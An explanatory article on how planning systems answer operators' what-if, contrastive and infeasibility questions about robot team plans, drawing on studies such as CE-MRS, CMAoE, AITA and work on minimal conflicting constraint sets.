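# What-if explanations for people who supervise robot teams

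## What does a robot team's operator decide, and what is a what-if query?

A robot team is a group of robots that share a set of tasks. Usually a program called the planner assigns tasks to the robots, and a person called the operator supervises the team and can approve, change or override the assignments. In a what-if explanation, the operator proposes a change, such as giving a task to a different robot, and the program computes and shows what would happen as a result.

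Consider an emergency team of four robots: a dump truck, two fire trucks and an ambulance. They have to clear one large and two small piles of debris, set up a camp, rescue two people and defuse a bomb, seven tasks in all, and a person must approve the plan before any of them moves. Schneider, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CE-MRS*, built this case for an experiment on finding errors behind such plans. The dump truck can carry 5,000 pounds but drives at only 4 metres per second. A fire truck carries 1,500 pounds at 7 metres per second, the ambulance 2,500 pounds at 8, and the ambulance has the only stretcher. Matching equipment to tasks gives these possibilities:

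| Task | What it needs | Robots that can do it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the large debris | 4,200 lb capacity, forklift | Dump truck |
| Clear small debris (two piles) | 500 to 1,200 lb capacity, robotic arm, forklift | Either fire truck |
| Set up the camp | 2,000 lb capacity, robotic arm | Ambulance |
| Rescue a person (two people) | 100 to 200 lb capacity, stretcher, camp already standing | Ambulance |
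| Defuse the bomb | Robotic arm | Either fire truck, or the ambulance |

### Three problems in one plan

Task allocation means deciding which robot does which task. Scheduling means setting each task's start and end times, which also sets the order of the tasks. Motion planning means finding the routes. Schneider and colleagues write the finished plan as S = ⟨A, σ, M⟩, where A is the allocation, σ is the schedule and M is the set of routes. A is a grid of zeros and ones with a row for each task and a column for each robot, and a 1 means that the robot has that task.

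The planner computes all of this from a planning model, which describes the robots, tasks, constraints and goals. In the emergency case, the model contains each robot's equipment and speed, each task's requirements, and the precedence constraints, which specify the tasks that must end before others may start. A plan is infeasible if it breaks any constraint, for example, if a robot lacks what its task needs, a rescue begins before the camp is set up, or no valid route exists.

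If each task gets one robot, the table allows only twelve allocations (two candidates for each small pile, three for the bomb, one for everything else), few enough to list by hand. But each allocation permits several orders of work and many routes, and Schneider and colleagues also let robots work together on a task, so there are far more than twelve possible plans.

The harder part is that the three problems affect one another. Suppose the planner has sent a fire truck to the bomb, and the operator would rather send the ambulance because it is faster. If going there first delays the ambulance by ten minutes, the camp starts ten minutes late, and so do both rescues, since neither can begin without the camp. The fire truck now has a gap in its schedule and a different route. The effect on the makespan, the time from the start until the last task is finished, depends on the rest of the team.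 If the second rescue was going to finish last, the mission now takes ten minutes longer. But if the slow dump truck was going to be busy for fifteen minutes after that rescue, the makespan does not change.

Routes can also affect the allocation. A blocked road lengthens a drive, which delays a task, and the delay may make another robot the better choice. Schneider and colleagues conclude that an explanation of a team's plan has to draw on allocation, schedule and routes together, much as the planner does. An operator who sees only the new allocation would not know about the late rescues.

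### The operator's part before and during a mission

Before a mission, the operator checks the plan and decides whether to approve it. The operator has to check the planning model as well as the plan, because even a good planner can only find the best plan for the model it received, and that model may be wrong if somebody typed in the wrong speed or left out a requirement. Checking is hard work even for small problems. In a pilot test, Schneider and colleagues found that it took considerable effort with just four robots and seven tasks.

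Once the robots are moving, the operator monitors them, asks for a new plan when circumstances change (replanning), and overrides the plan when it has to stop. These tasks depend on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. For example, under the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for the company Enhanced Patrol, the pilot lays out routes in advance, the drones follow them automatically, and the pilot may fly by hand when necessary. The control station must display each drone's position, altitude, speed, battery and signal strength, and alert the pilot to a lost link, a drone leaving its permitted area or an intruding aircraft.

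That waiver took effect on 13 August 2026 and lets one pilot operate up to six small drones. It is an exception to the ordinary US rule of one small drone per pilot at a time, which the FAA explains in *Request and Manage a Part 107 Operational Waiver*. Waivers have more commonly allowed four. Player and Stoltz (2026), in *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*, date the first such approval for drones made by their employer, Skydio, to September 2025, when the FAA let one Las Vegas police pilot oversee up to four. The New York Power Authority received approval in January 2026, and twelve more public safety agencies did in March. FAA officials assess each system separately and typically settle on something like one to four, depending on the automation, human factors and mission complexity, according to Zoldi in *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*.

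For larger aircraft, the evidence comes from simulators. Wisk (2026), a Boeing subsidiary that develops autonomous air taxis, announced on 15 July 2026 that it had tested having one ground supervisor oversee three simulated aircraft in a joint exercise with NASA. Air traffic controllers took part, and the scenarios included both routine flight and emergencies. Wisk takes the exercise as proof that the one-to-three ratio is feasible. Its announcement lists workload and situation awareness among the measures but gives no scores, so outsiders cannot tell how close the supervisors came to their limit. In a research overview quoted by AVweb, NASA says more cautiously that one pilot "could potentially manage multiple aircraft remotely".

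These ratios count vehicles, which is a poor measure of how hard a plan is to check. Player and Stoltz describe a pilot who starts four inspections at once and watches them. No inspection has to wait for another, unlike in the example of the camp and the rescues. In their other examples, which are closer to team planning, a second drone relieves one whose battery is running low, or the pilot sends a second drone to a new emergency call while the first flies home. The Skydio interface also lets the pilot pause every drone with a single click, an override that hardly needs an explanation. But when choosing which drone takes over, the pilot may well want to know how the choice would affect the next call, because the drone that goes is no longer available for it.

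### Queries, foils and explanations

A what-if query names a change and asks what would follow from it, as in "What if the ambulance defused the bomb?" The foil is the alternative the operator has in mind, with which the plan is compared. In this example, it is the plan in which the ambulance defuses the bomb. Operators seldom have a complete foil. They usually name one change and leave the new times and routes to be worked out.

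The same operator could have asked, "Why is a fire truck defusing the bomb, and not the ambulance?" A contrastive explanation answers this by comparing the plan with the foil. The answer might be that both vehicles have the robotic arm, but the rescues would start ten minutes later if the ambulance defused the bomb. The why-question and the what-if query have the same foil and can share most of the computation, but the why-question implies a slight objection, while the what-if query may come from simple curiosity.

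In a reverse query, the operator names a wanted result and asks what would have to be different to get it, for example, "What would have to be different for a fire truck to set up the camp on its own?" The answer, often called a counterfactual explanation, is that the truck would have to carry 2,000 pounds instead of 1,500, or the camp would have to weigh no more than 1,500. A reverse query can have several correct answers, and some will be useless to an operator who can change neither the truck nor the camp.

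Authors use the terms "contrastive" and "counterfactual" differently. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, calls a question contrastive if it asks why an agent did one thing rather than another, and counterfactual if it asks a hypothetical about something the agent did not do. By this definition, a what-if query is counterfactual. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, nearly reverse this usage. They sort questions by a well-known three-step ladder of causal reasoning, placing "why this instead of that?" under counterfactuals and "what if I do X?" one step lower, under interventions. Schneider and colleagues use both "contrastive" and "counterfactual" for the same explanations.

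Contrastive and counterfactual explanations also differ in what the answer contains. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) treats a contrastive explanation as an account of the difference between two outcomes, and a counterfactual one as a search for the smallest change of input that would alter the outcome. The two are hard to tell apart when only two outcomes are possible, as when a bank either grants or refuses a loan. A team's plan has many alternatives, so the distinction remains useful for robot teams. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) follows a similar usage, in which counterfactual explanations identify the past events that would have brought the foil about. From here on, "contrastive" refers to the comparison of plan and foil, and "counterfactual explanation" only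 to the answer to a reverse query, even where the cited papers use different terms.

### Why people ask by contrast

The case for building explanations around foils comes mostly from the computer scientist Tim Miller, who surveyed more than 250 papers in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller argues that people ask for explanations when something seems abnormal or unexpected. The event they observed is the fact (P), and the event they expected is the foil (Q). Their question amounts to "Why P rather than Q?" even when they mention only P, and listeners are good at guessing Q.

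Whether an answer is good then depends on the foil. *Explainable AI* (2017), by Miller and colleagues, gives the example of a Mr. Jones who opened a window "because he was hot". That does not help someone who wondered why he did not turn on the air conditioner, since being hot would explain either action. Similarly, in the emergency team, "The fire truck has a robotic arm" is true but a bad answer for an operator who had the ambulance in mind, because the ambulance has one too.

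Contrast also makes the explainer's job easier, because someone who knows the foil can leave out every cause the two cases share. Winikoff gives the example of a software agent that fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. When asked why it fetched the card, the agent has six reasons to give, including that a colleague was out of the office and that it prefers kitchen coffee to the coffee shop. When asked why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, it has two: its own card was available, and it prefers to use its own. If the questioner doesn't state the foil, Winikoff's method collects every possible foil and keeps any reason that matters for at least one of them, so the answer can grow again. An interface that gets operators to state the foil therefore saves them some reading.

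*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive. He adds that even if they were, older theories of explanation could accommodate this. The dispute matters little for an operator's display, because people often ask why one thing happened rather than another, and a contrastive answer is shorter.

A more important practical weakness is that, on Miller's account, the question begins with surprise, which requires an expectation. An operator who doesn't know what a sensible plan would look like, or who finds a faulty plan normal, has no foil and so doesn't ask. Schneider and colleagues recognise this, so they tested whether people could tell a sound plan from an unsound one before showing them any explanation.

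### Understanding, accepting and acting

A clear answer to a what-if query could help an operator in three ways. The operator may understand the plan, and be able to state why the planner chose it or predict what the robots will do next. The operator may accept the plan more readily, which researchers tend to measure with ratings of trust or satisfaction. Or the operator may act better, by stopping a bad plan, leaving a good one alone, or making a correction that helps the mission. Each of these benefits can occur without the others, so understanding a plan doesn't always lead an operator to accept it, and accepting it doesn't always lead to good decisions.

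A planning model might list a fire truck's capacity as 2,500 pounds when the truck can carry only 1,500. The planner sends the truck to set up the camp. The operator asks why it didn't send the ambulance instead, and learns that the truck can carry the load and is closer. This answer is faithful to the planning model and easy to follow. The operator understands the plan and approves it, and the truck arrives at a load it cannot lift. If the answer had included the 2,500-pound figure, an operator who knew the trucks might have spotted the error and rejected the plan, which would have lowered acceptance but improved the mission's outcome.

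Winikoff's experiment measured which answers people preferred, how much they trusted the system, how well they felt they understood it, and how confident they were that it was correct. The operator could have given high ratings on all four measures and still approved the overloaded truck.

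## How does a planner work out the effect of a change?

Most systems answer a what-if query by planning again. A program turns the query into a constraint, adds it to the planning model, runs the planner and compares the new plan with the old one. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) works out this procedure in detail for planners that handle durations as well as the order of actions. Marfil and colleagues still describe the procedure in their 2026 review as the way to answer contrastive questions about a plan, and *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends it to systems in which some quantities change continuously.

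If Π is the planning model and φ is the constraint, the enlarged model is Π × φ. Krarup and colleagues define it by the condition that any plan for Π × φ is a plan for Π that also satisfies φ. Adding φ can therefore only rule plans out, and the planner has to find a good one among those that remain.

### From a question to a constraint

To show the translation, Krarup and colleagues use two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, and six shelves in a ring. One pallet has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and another from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot has to set up a shelf before any robot can unload there, and it cannot set up a shelf while holding a pallet. Two robots cannot be at the same shelf at once. In the planner's solution, Tom goes ahead to set up both shelves while Jerry carries the pallets, one after the other. The plan's makespan, or total duration, is 20.003 minutes. The extra 0.003 minutes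 come from tiny gaps between actions that depend on each other.

Early in this plan, Tom stops at shelf 6, beside the second pallet, and leaves without loading it. An operator might well ask why.

The planner accepts only facts, actions and goals, so the program expresses that question by adding a new fact to the model, "Tom has loaded pallet 2 at shelf 6", which is false at the start. It changes the loading action so that finishing the action makes the fact true, and it adds the fact to the goals. A plan is then complete only if Tom loads that pallet, and the planner can solve the new problem with no change to its code. The new plan takes 23.502 minutes. Tom sets up both shelves and drives back for the pallet, while Jerry waits at shelf 5 with the other pallet for eleven minutes until Tom is out of the way.

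Forbidding an action works the other way round. Tom's last move in the original plan is a drive from shelf 1 to shelf 2, which looks pointless because Tom has no tasks left. To find a plan without that drive, the program adds the fact "Tom has not made this drive", sets it to true at the start, makes the drive delete it, and requires it to be true at the end. The best plan it then finds again takes 23.502 minutes. If Tom stays at shelf 1, Jerry cannot get in to deliver, so Tom has to fetch the second pallet after all. Planning again is most useful in cases like this, where a list of Tom's own tasks would not reveal the reason for the drive.

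Krarup and colleagues translate seven forms of question, including ones that reverse two actions, confine an action to a time window or delay it. For instance, making Tom set up shelf 1 at least eight minutes later delays the last delivery by 7.5 minutes. An operator can also stack questions, because each answer comes with its own enlarged model and the next question can add another constraint to it. Some constraints leave no possible plan. If Tom loads the pallet instead of setting up shelf 6, both robots end up holding pallets with nowhere to unload them, so there is no new plan to compare with the original.

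A planner also satisfies constraints literally. When Krarup and colleagues asked why Tom does not set up shelf 4, the planner sent Tom to shelf 4, had the shelf set up, and then continued much as before. The makespan rose to 23.004 minutes, and no pallet was ever placed on the shelf. This tells the operator how much time a useless stop adds, which hardly anyone would want to know. Krarup and colleagues then wrote a stricter translation of the question, which requires the action to contribute to a goal. The planner then produced a 29-minute plan in which Tom unloads a pallet at shelf 4, immediately picks it up again and carries it on. A question that states what the shelf is for would probably work better.

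### Comparing the two plans

A separate program checks the new plan against the original planning model before anyone sees it. The next step is to compare the new plan with the old one. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) defines this comparison as the actions kept, the actions removed, the actions added, and the difference in cost.

Such a list can overstate the effects of the operator's change, because a planner that starts afresh may rearrange things that could have stayed. *Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) addresses this problem in scheduling observation satellites, where an operator asks why the schedule leaves out a customer's order. The program forces the order in, solves again, and lists the orders that dropped out along with the lost value. It then checks, for each lost order, whether a valid schedule could hold both that order and the new one. If so, it removes the lost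 order from the list, since the change did not require dropping it. The program checks only for validity, so keeping that order might still reduce value elsewhere.

For robot teams, the effect of a change also depends on which parts of the plan the planner may revise. Schneider and colleagues let the operator change only the allocation, and their system, CE-MRS, derives the new schedule and routes from it. Other methods fix the one assignment that the operator named and let the planner reconsider all the others. The two approaches can give different answers to the same query, even for a very small team.

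### Two robots and three tasks

Suppose robot A needs 4, 6 and 5 minutes for tasks 1, 2 and 3, and robot B needs 7, 5 and 9. The tasks can go in any order, each robot does one at a time, and driving takes no time. The best plan gives tasks 1 and 3 to A and task 2 to B. A finishes after 9 minutes and B after 5, so the makespan is 9 minutes.

The operator asks, "What if B did task 1?" That leaves four allocations:

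| Robot A | Robot B | A finishes | B finishes | Makespan | Tasks moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 1 | 11 | 7 | 11 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 5 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 6 | 16 | 16 | 3 |
| none | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 21 | 21 | 2 |

The best of these plans takes 11 minutes, but it also moves task 2, which the operator did not ask about. The plan that reassigns only task 1 takes 12 minutes. The change therefore adds two minutes if the rest of the team may adjust to it, and three if not.

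Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, built a method, CMAoE, that can produce either answer. It works on problems in the form of a mixed-integer program, in which the unknowns are numbers, some of them whole numbers, and the constraints are equations and inequalities. For the two robots, let x(r,t) be 1 if robot r has task t in the original plan and 0 if not, and let x′(r,t) be the same for the new plan. The operator's query becomes the constraint

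x′(B,1) = 1.

To count the changes, CMAoE adds a variable z(r,t) for every pair of robot and task, with three constraints:

z(r,t) ≥ x′(r,t) − x(r,t), z(r,t) ≥ x(r,t) − x′(r,t), z(r,t) ≥ 0.

Wherever the two plans differ, one of the subtractions gives 1, so z must be at least 1. Wherever they agree, z can be 0, and the solver will make it 0 because the new objective charges for it:

minimise α × makespan + β × (sum of all z).

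One moved task adds 2 to the sum, since the robot that loses it goes from 1 to 0 and the robot that gains it goes from 0 to 1. The 11-minute plan moves two tasks and scores 11α + 4β, while the 12-minute plan moves one and scores 12α + 2β. The 11-minute plan is better whenever α is more than twice β. In general, moving one more task is worthwhile only if it saves at least 2β/α minutes.

Zehtabi and colleagues use the two extremes. Their quality-first version, Q-CMAoE, makes α far larger than β and would return the 11-minute plan. The change-first version, C-CMAoE, makes β far larger and would return the 12-minute plan. In each version, the smaller weight settles ties. If several plans are equally quick, Q-CMAoE picks the one that disturbs the fewest tasks. A planner with no such rule may return any of them, and Khan counts it as a failure when an explanation changes only because somebody reran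 the solver with a different random seed. Even Q-CMAoE can leave ties, since two plans may be equally quick and disturb the same number of tasks.

Zehtabi and colleagues favour small changes because a plan close to the original is more plausible in the real world, and a long list of differences could frustrate the reader. For an operator, the choice depends more on whether the mission has started. Before it starts, all the robots are still at the depot and moving a second task disrupts nothing, so the 11-minute plan is the fair answer. An interface that showed only the 12-minute plan would make the operator's idea look a minute worse than it is. Once the robots are on their way, and perhaps loaded for particular jobs, the 12-minute plan may be closer to what the operator had in mind. The interface could show both plans in two lines of text.

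CMAoE produces explanations of two lengths. The abstract explanation gives only the difference in quality, here two minutes. The full explanation lists every assignment that changed, grouped by robot, and what each contributed to the objective. In CMAoE's user studies, both left people more satisfied with an unfavourable result than a bare apology did. The full explanation suits objectives that are sums, such as total distance, because each change then adds or subtracts its own amount. A makespan is a maximum, so it cannot be split up this way. Here, moving task 1 takes four minutes off A's work and adds seven to B's, while moving task 2 takes five off B's and adds six to A's. None of these figures is equal to the two-minute delay.

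Neither version explains why the mission cannot be quicker. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) finds the reason by requiring a plan that includes the operator's change and is no worse than the original. If the original is the best plan and the change does harm, no plan can meet both requirements, and the constraints that conflict are the explanation. In the two-robot example, B must do task 1 and everything must be finished in 9 minutes. An operator can check mentally that this is impossible. Task 1 takes B 7 minutes, which leaves too little time for either of the other tasks, so A must do both, and that takes 11 minutes.

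### How long an answer takes

Zehtabi and colleagues tested CMAoE on four kinds of problem: packing items from several owners into a shared depot, allocating tasks to agents with limited workloads, seating wedding guests, and routing vehicles to a set of points. For each problem size, they generated ten random cases and picked ten unmet wishes in each, such as an item left out of the depot. This gave 100 queries per size, each with a 60-second limit for building and solving the model.

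Answering a query was faster than solving the original problem for seating and routing, and slower for packing and task allocation. The difference usually stayed within a factor of ten and did not widen as the problems grew. A tenfold slowdown is fine if the original plan took two seconds, but an operator whose planner needs five minutes will not wait fifty for an answer. Zehtabi and colleagues tested task allocation with up to 1,000 tasks but routing with no more than 12 points, so their results provide little evidence about routes of realistic size. Their routing model contains a constraint for every subset of the points, so each additional point roughly doubles its size.

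They also compared the two versions on the smallest problems and concluded that in most cases the solutions do not differ much. Their figures support this only for packing, where plan quality and number of changes were identical for 67 of 100 queries. The count was 39 for seating, 30 for task allocation and 9 for routing. If differences of less than 30% also count as agreement, the counts become 77, 49, 30 and 33, still less than half of the 400 queries in total. Task allocation and routing are the two problems most like a robot team's, and the two versions usually gave different results on them. The choice between quality first and change first therefore matters more to an operator than the paper suggests.

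None of the four problems has precedence constraints or a makespan. Krarup and colleagues come closer with tests on standard benchmarks from planning competitions: a space station crew's timetable, trucks and hoists that stack crates, and a building's lifts. They generated 840 random questions and gave the planner three minutes for each, or six for the hardest problem. For every problem, the median extra time compared with the original plan was below four seconds. Individual questions ranged from 117 seconds slower to 245 seconds faster.

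For 86 of the 840 questions, the planner found no plan before time ran out. Of these questions, 29 were about the hardest problem, and 30 ruled out an action in the original plan. Some of those actions may have been necessary, in which case no plan existed, but the planner could not prove this. An operator who has no plan after three minutes therefore cannot tell whether the search is slow or the request is impossible.

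A planner can often still find a plan after several questions have each added a constraint. Krarup and colleagues added up to twelve constraints to each of 30 problems, and after the last one was added, 20 problems could still be solved within five minutes. When the planner failed, the cause was usually a single difficult constraint rather than the number of constraints. Volunteers who used the full interface asked about five questions on average, so the test went well beyond typical use.

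### Answering from a simulated negotiation

*'Why didn't you allocate this task to them?'* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) takes a different approach. Its system, AITA, allocates tasks to a team of people who each know their own costs but have only a rough idea of everyone else's. When a member objects, AITA shows where the objection would lead if the team bargained over it, rather than comparing two plans for the whole team.

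In the bargaining, AITA offers an allocation, and every member accepts or rejects it. If anybody rejects it, the next person in line offers whichever allocation costs them least among those not yet offered, and so on until everyone agrees or no allocations remain. Delay carries a penalty. Before proposing anything, AITA simulates this process with the true costs by backward induction, starting from the last possible offer and working back to the first. At each step it works out what a member would end up with after refusing, and hence what that member would accept. It then proposes the resulting allocation. Zahedi and colleagues call this allocation fair, in the sense that no member could have bargained for one that cost them less and that the others would also accept.

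With m tasks and n people there are n^m possible allocations, or 32 for five tasks and two people. Zahedi and colleagues assume that a person who objects considers only the allocations that give one task to someone else, of which there are m × (n − 1), or five in this case. In their example of two people and five research projects, one person has projects 2 and 5 and wants the colleague to take project 2. AITA responds by simulating a negotiation that starts from the allocation this person wants, excludes AITA's original proposal and uses the true costs. After three steps, the negotiation reaches an allocation whose cost to the person who objected is no lower. The explanation reveals only the teammates' costs that matter in those steps.

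The length of an explanation depends on what people wrongly believe. In simulations with two people and five projects, the longest explanation had eight steps, out of a possible 31. Explanations grew when people underestimated how burdensome the work was for their teammates, because they then wrongly thought a better arrangement was possible. People who overestimated that burden saw no better arrangement, so they did not ask for an explanation.

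Zahedi and colleagues also put AITA's proposals to 38 students in two invented scenarios, cooking a restaurant meal and dividing a class project. Most found the proposals fair, and those who did not rated three explanations from 1 to 5. For the class project, the negotiation scored 4.4 for how convincing it was, against 3.4 for a complete list of everyone's costs and 2.8 for a bare statement that the others would refuse. It was also the hardest of the three to understand, at 3.8. For the meal, which had only three tasks, the negotiation and the complete list were equally convincing. Only the students who objected gave ratings, so the sample is small.

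AITA's team members are people who would rather do less work. Robots have no such preference, so an operator who asks about the ambulance is not trying to reduce its workload for its sake. The method might still suit a team whose robots belong to several companies that want to keep their costs private. But hiding costs is a drawback for an operator who has to check the planning model, because wrong costs can stay hidden too.

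### When the operator's plan beats the planner's

CMAoE assumes that the original plan is optimal, and the proof that AITA can always answer an objection requires its simulated bargaining to be exact. The assumption of optimality comes from the usual definition of an explanation. In *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) require an explanation to let the questioner verify either that the planner could not have produced the foil or that the foil is no better than the plan. Schneider and colleagues adopt the same two cases, neither of which allows for a foil that is better than the plan.

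This would do no harm with an optimal planner. Every plan for the enlarged model is also a plan for the original one, so the planner would already have found any better plan. But planners for large problems with durations mostly rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that steer the search towards promising plans, and they stop when time runs out. Adding a constraint can then improve the result, because it cuts off an unproductive part of the search.

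Krarup and colleagues saw this happen often on their harder problems. In the most extreme case, the makespan of a crate-stacking plan fell by a third, from about 256 to about 171. A program had generated the question at random, so the improvement didn't depend on anyone spotting a weakness in the plan. An operator who knows the site should do at least as well.

Suppose a quick, suboptimal plan gives tasks 1 and 2 to robot A and task 3 to robot B, for a makespan of 10 minutes. The operator asks, "What if B did task 2?" A quality-first planner may rearrange everything else, so it gives task 3 to A and reports that the mission would take 9 minutes, a minute less than before. A change-first planner makes as few changes as possible, so it leaves task 3 with B and reports that the mission would take 14 minutes, four minutes longer than before. An operator who saw only the change-first answer would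 reject a change that could shorten the mission.

A heuristic planner can also make a foil look worse than it is. For one of the random questions about the space station crew, the planner returned a plan 2,541 longer than the original 2,880. The constraint may have been that damaging, or the planner may have searched badly. Krarup and colleagues point out that we can't tell which from the figures, because nobody knows the optimum for either problem. An accurate display would label such a result as the best plan found so far. If the foil turned out better than the original plan, the display would offer the foil for approval instead of a justification of the original.

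### When the planning model is wrong

More computing time can fix a poor search but not a wrong planning model. The planner uses the same model to make both plans and to check the new one, so an error in the model affects every step.

Suppose robot B needs 3 minutes for task 1, but someone mistyped it as 7 in the model. The operator asks what would happen if B did task 1, and the system replies that the mission would take two minutes longer. In fact, B could do tasks 1 and 2 in 8 minutes while A did task 3 in 5, and the mission would end a minute sooner than under the planner's plan. The planner made no mistake, yet the reply gets even the direction of the effect wrong. As with the overloaded fire truck, the operator would have a better chance of catching the error if the reply showed the 7-minute figure.

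Asking more what-if questions helps with only some errors in the model, because the constraints they add can only remove plans. An operator who knows that a robot must not enter a certain corridor can forbid that route and get a realistic answer, even if the model allows it. But if the model understates what a fire truck can carry, the planner will report that any load above the model's limit is impossible, however the operator phrases the question.

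For those errors the operator has to change the data. *ORPilot* (2026), which describes a tool that builds optimisation models with a language model's help, makes the same distinction between what-if queries. Some add, remove or alter a constraint or the objective, and others put new numbers into a model whose structure stays the same. The solver runs again in both cases. The operator of the two robots could ask, "What if B needed only 3 minutes for task 1?" and would get the 8-minute plan. Trying other values would show that the original plan stays the best as long as B needs at least 4 minutes. An operator who isn't sure whether the right figure is 6 or 7 doesn't need to find out, but one who suspects it is 3 should time the robot.

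## What can the system say when a change is impossible?

Suppose the two-robot mission must finish within 10 minutes. The planner's own plan takes 9 minutes, so it is still valid. The operator asks again, "What if B did task 1?" The best plan with that change takes 11 minutes, so the planner finds no valid plan and reports "infeasible".

An operator who is told only that a change is infeasible can do little except drop the idea. B might lack a tool that task 1 needs, which would rule the change out. But the mission might be just a minute too long, which a phone call could fix, or somebody might have mistyped a figure in the planning model. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Decision-Making for Workforce allocation*, Strahl, Hall and colleagues (2024) describe the same difficulty at Airbus, where a program assigns about 20 teams of workers to anything from a few dozen tasks to a thousand. They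 argue that a bare report of infeasibility frustrates users and makes them distrust the program, though they had not yet evaluated their own prototype with users.

A fuller answer can name the constraints that clash, or it can name a change that would make the idea possible.

### Naming the conflict

A minimal conflicting set is a group of constraints that no plan can satisfy together. If any one of them is removed, some plan can satisfy the rest. Strahl and colleagues call it a minimal unsatisfiable subset, Lera-Leri and colleagues call it an irreducible infeasible subsystem, and *Leveraging Conflicting Constraints in Solving Vehicle Routing Problems* (2021) calls it a minimal unsat core.

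The simplest way to find one is the deletion filter, which *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (2023) credits to Chinneck and Dravnieks (1991). The program removes one constraint and solves the problem again. If there is still no valid plan, the conflict did not depend on that constraint, which stays out. If a valid plan appears, the constraint goes back in. One pass through the list is enough. For the two robots, it goes like this:

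| Constraint removed | Best plan under the remaining constraints | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some robot must do task 1 | None | Stays out |
| Some robot must do task 2 | 7 minutes (A does 3, B does 1) | Goes back in |
| Some robot must do task 3 | 7 minutes (A does 2, B does 1) | Goes back in |
| The mission must end within 10 minutes | 11 minutes (A does 2 and 3, B does 1) | Goes back in |
| B must do task 1 | 5 minutes (A does 3, B does 2) | Goes back in |

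The first constraint is redundant because the operator's request already puts B on task 1. The other four form the minimal conflicting set. A good message would also include the times involved, which are 7 minutes for B on task 1 and 11 minutes for A on tasks 2 and 3.

The operator can check those figures for errors. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026), which is about language models that write constraint programs, uses a minimal conflicting set in a similar way. The language model has to decide whether one of the listed constraints misstates the problem and needs correcting, or whether they are all right and the problem has no solution. An operator faces the same choice, and four constraints are much easier to check than a whole planning model.

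The deletion filter solves one problem per constraint, which is slow for a large model, so commercial solvers include faster methods. Lera-Leri and colleagues used one such solver, CPLEX, on 5,900 questions about university degree plans. It typically found a conflict in about a hundredth of a second, and only a quarter of the questions took more than twice as long as solving the original problem.

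At every step, the filter also needs a definite answer on whether a plan exists, and a planner that runs out of time doesn't give one. If the program counts a timeout as "no plan", it may discard a constraint that belongs to the conflict, and the constraints it ends up showing may not conflict.

### Impossible, or merely worse?

Lera-Leri and colleagues require the new plan to be no worse than the original, which also helps to tell an impossible change from a harmful one. If the minimal conflicting set contains this requirement, the operator's change is possible but makes the plan worse. Otherwise, the change is impossible.

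In the deadline example, the 11-minute plan breaks the 10-minute deadline and is also slower than the original 9-minute plan. Either limit forms a minimal conflicting set with the other three constraints, but the solver returns only one set. If it returns the set with the 9-minute limit, the program will wrongly report to the operator that the change is allowed but slower. The program can avoid this error by first testing the change without the "no worse" requirement.

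### Long conflicts and several at once

Four constraints fit in a sentence, but a conflict can involve more. In one of Lera-Leri and colleagues' examples, a student asks why a programming course is not in semester 4 of a six-semester degree. A compulsory operating systems course runs only in autumn and requires one of two other courses. Both of those run only in spring and require the programming course. Taking programming in semester 4 would therefore push the next course to semester 6 and operating systems to semester 7, after the degree ends. The conflict consists of the student's request and eight constraints, which are hard to follow when listed in random order. A robot team's precedence constraints can form similar chains.

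Lera-Leri and colleagues order such a list by linking any two constraints that involve the same decision, and they prove that the resulting graph is always connected. They then had the language model GPT-4o turn the result into prose. On average, its explanations mentioned 84% of the reasons for degree plans and 85% for project schedules, compared with 64% and 69% when it received an unordered list. Even with ordering, the explanations left out about one reason in six, which could be the one the operator can change, so an interface should also show the constraints themselves. A language model without a solver did worse. When asked why the course was not in semester 3, it made up a clash with later courses, although semester 3 would have been just as good.

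A plan can also have more than one conflict. If B had no gripper and task 1 needed one, a later deadline would resolve the timing conflict but not the missing gripper. The best evidence on robots comes from collision avoidance rather than task planning. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026) studies programs that adjust robots' commands to keep them apart, and cases in which no commands satisfy all the separation rules at once. In 52 such cases with 6 to 16 robots, relaxing the rule for the pair that the paper's method identified made a solution possible 94% of the time. Rules of thumb, such as relaxing the rule for the closest pair, worked only 4% to 6% of the time. In the three cases where the method failed, a second conflict remained after the first was resolved.

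Strahl and colleagues therefore also compute minimal correction sets. A correction set is a group of constraints whose removal resolves every conflict, and it is minimal if removing only some of them would not be enough. When the gripper is missing, one such set is the gripper requirement and the deadline. In the Airbus prototype, users can settle conflicts one by one, or accept part of a correction set and have the program compute a new one for the remaining conflicts. They can also rank the tasks and let the program leave some out.

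### Loosening a constraint

The conflicting set does not show how far a deadline has to move. If the plan needs one more minute, the deadline doesn't have to be removed, but moving it by half a minute would not be enough. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) addresses a related problem for programs that sort cases into classes. It proves that no method can always find features of a case for which every possible change would alter the decision. A reliable answer has to include the new value.

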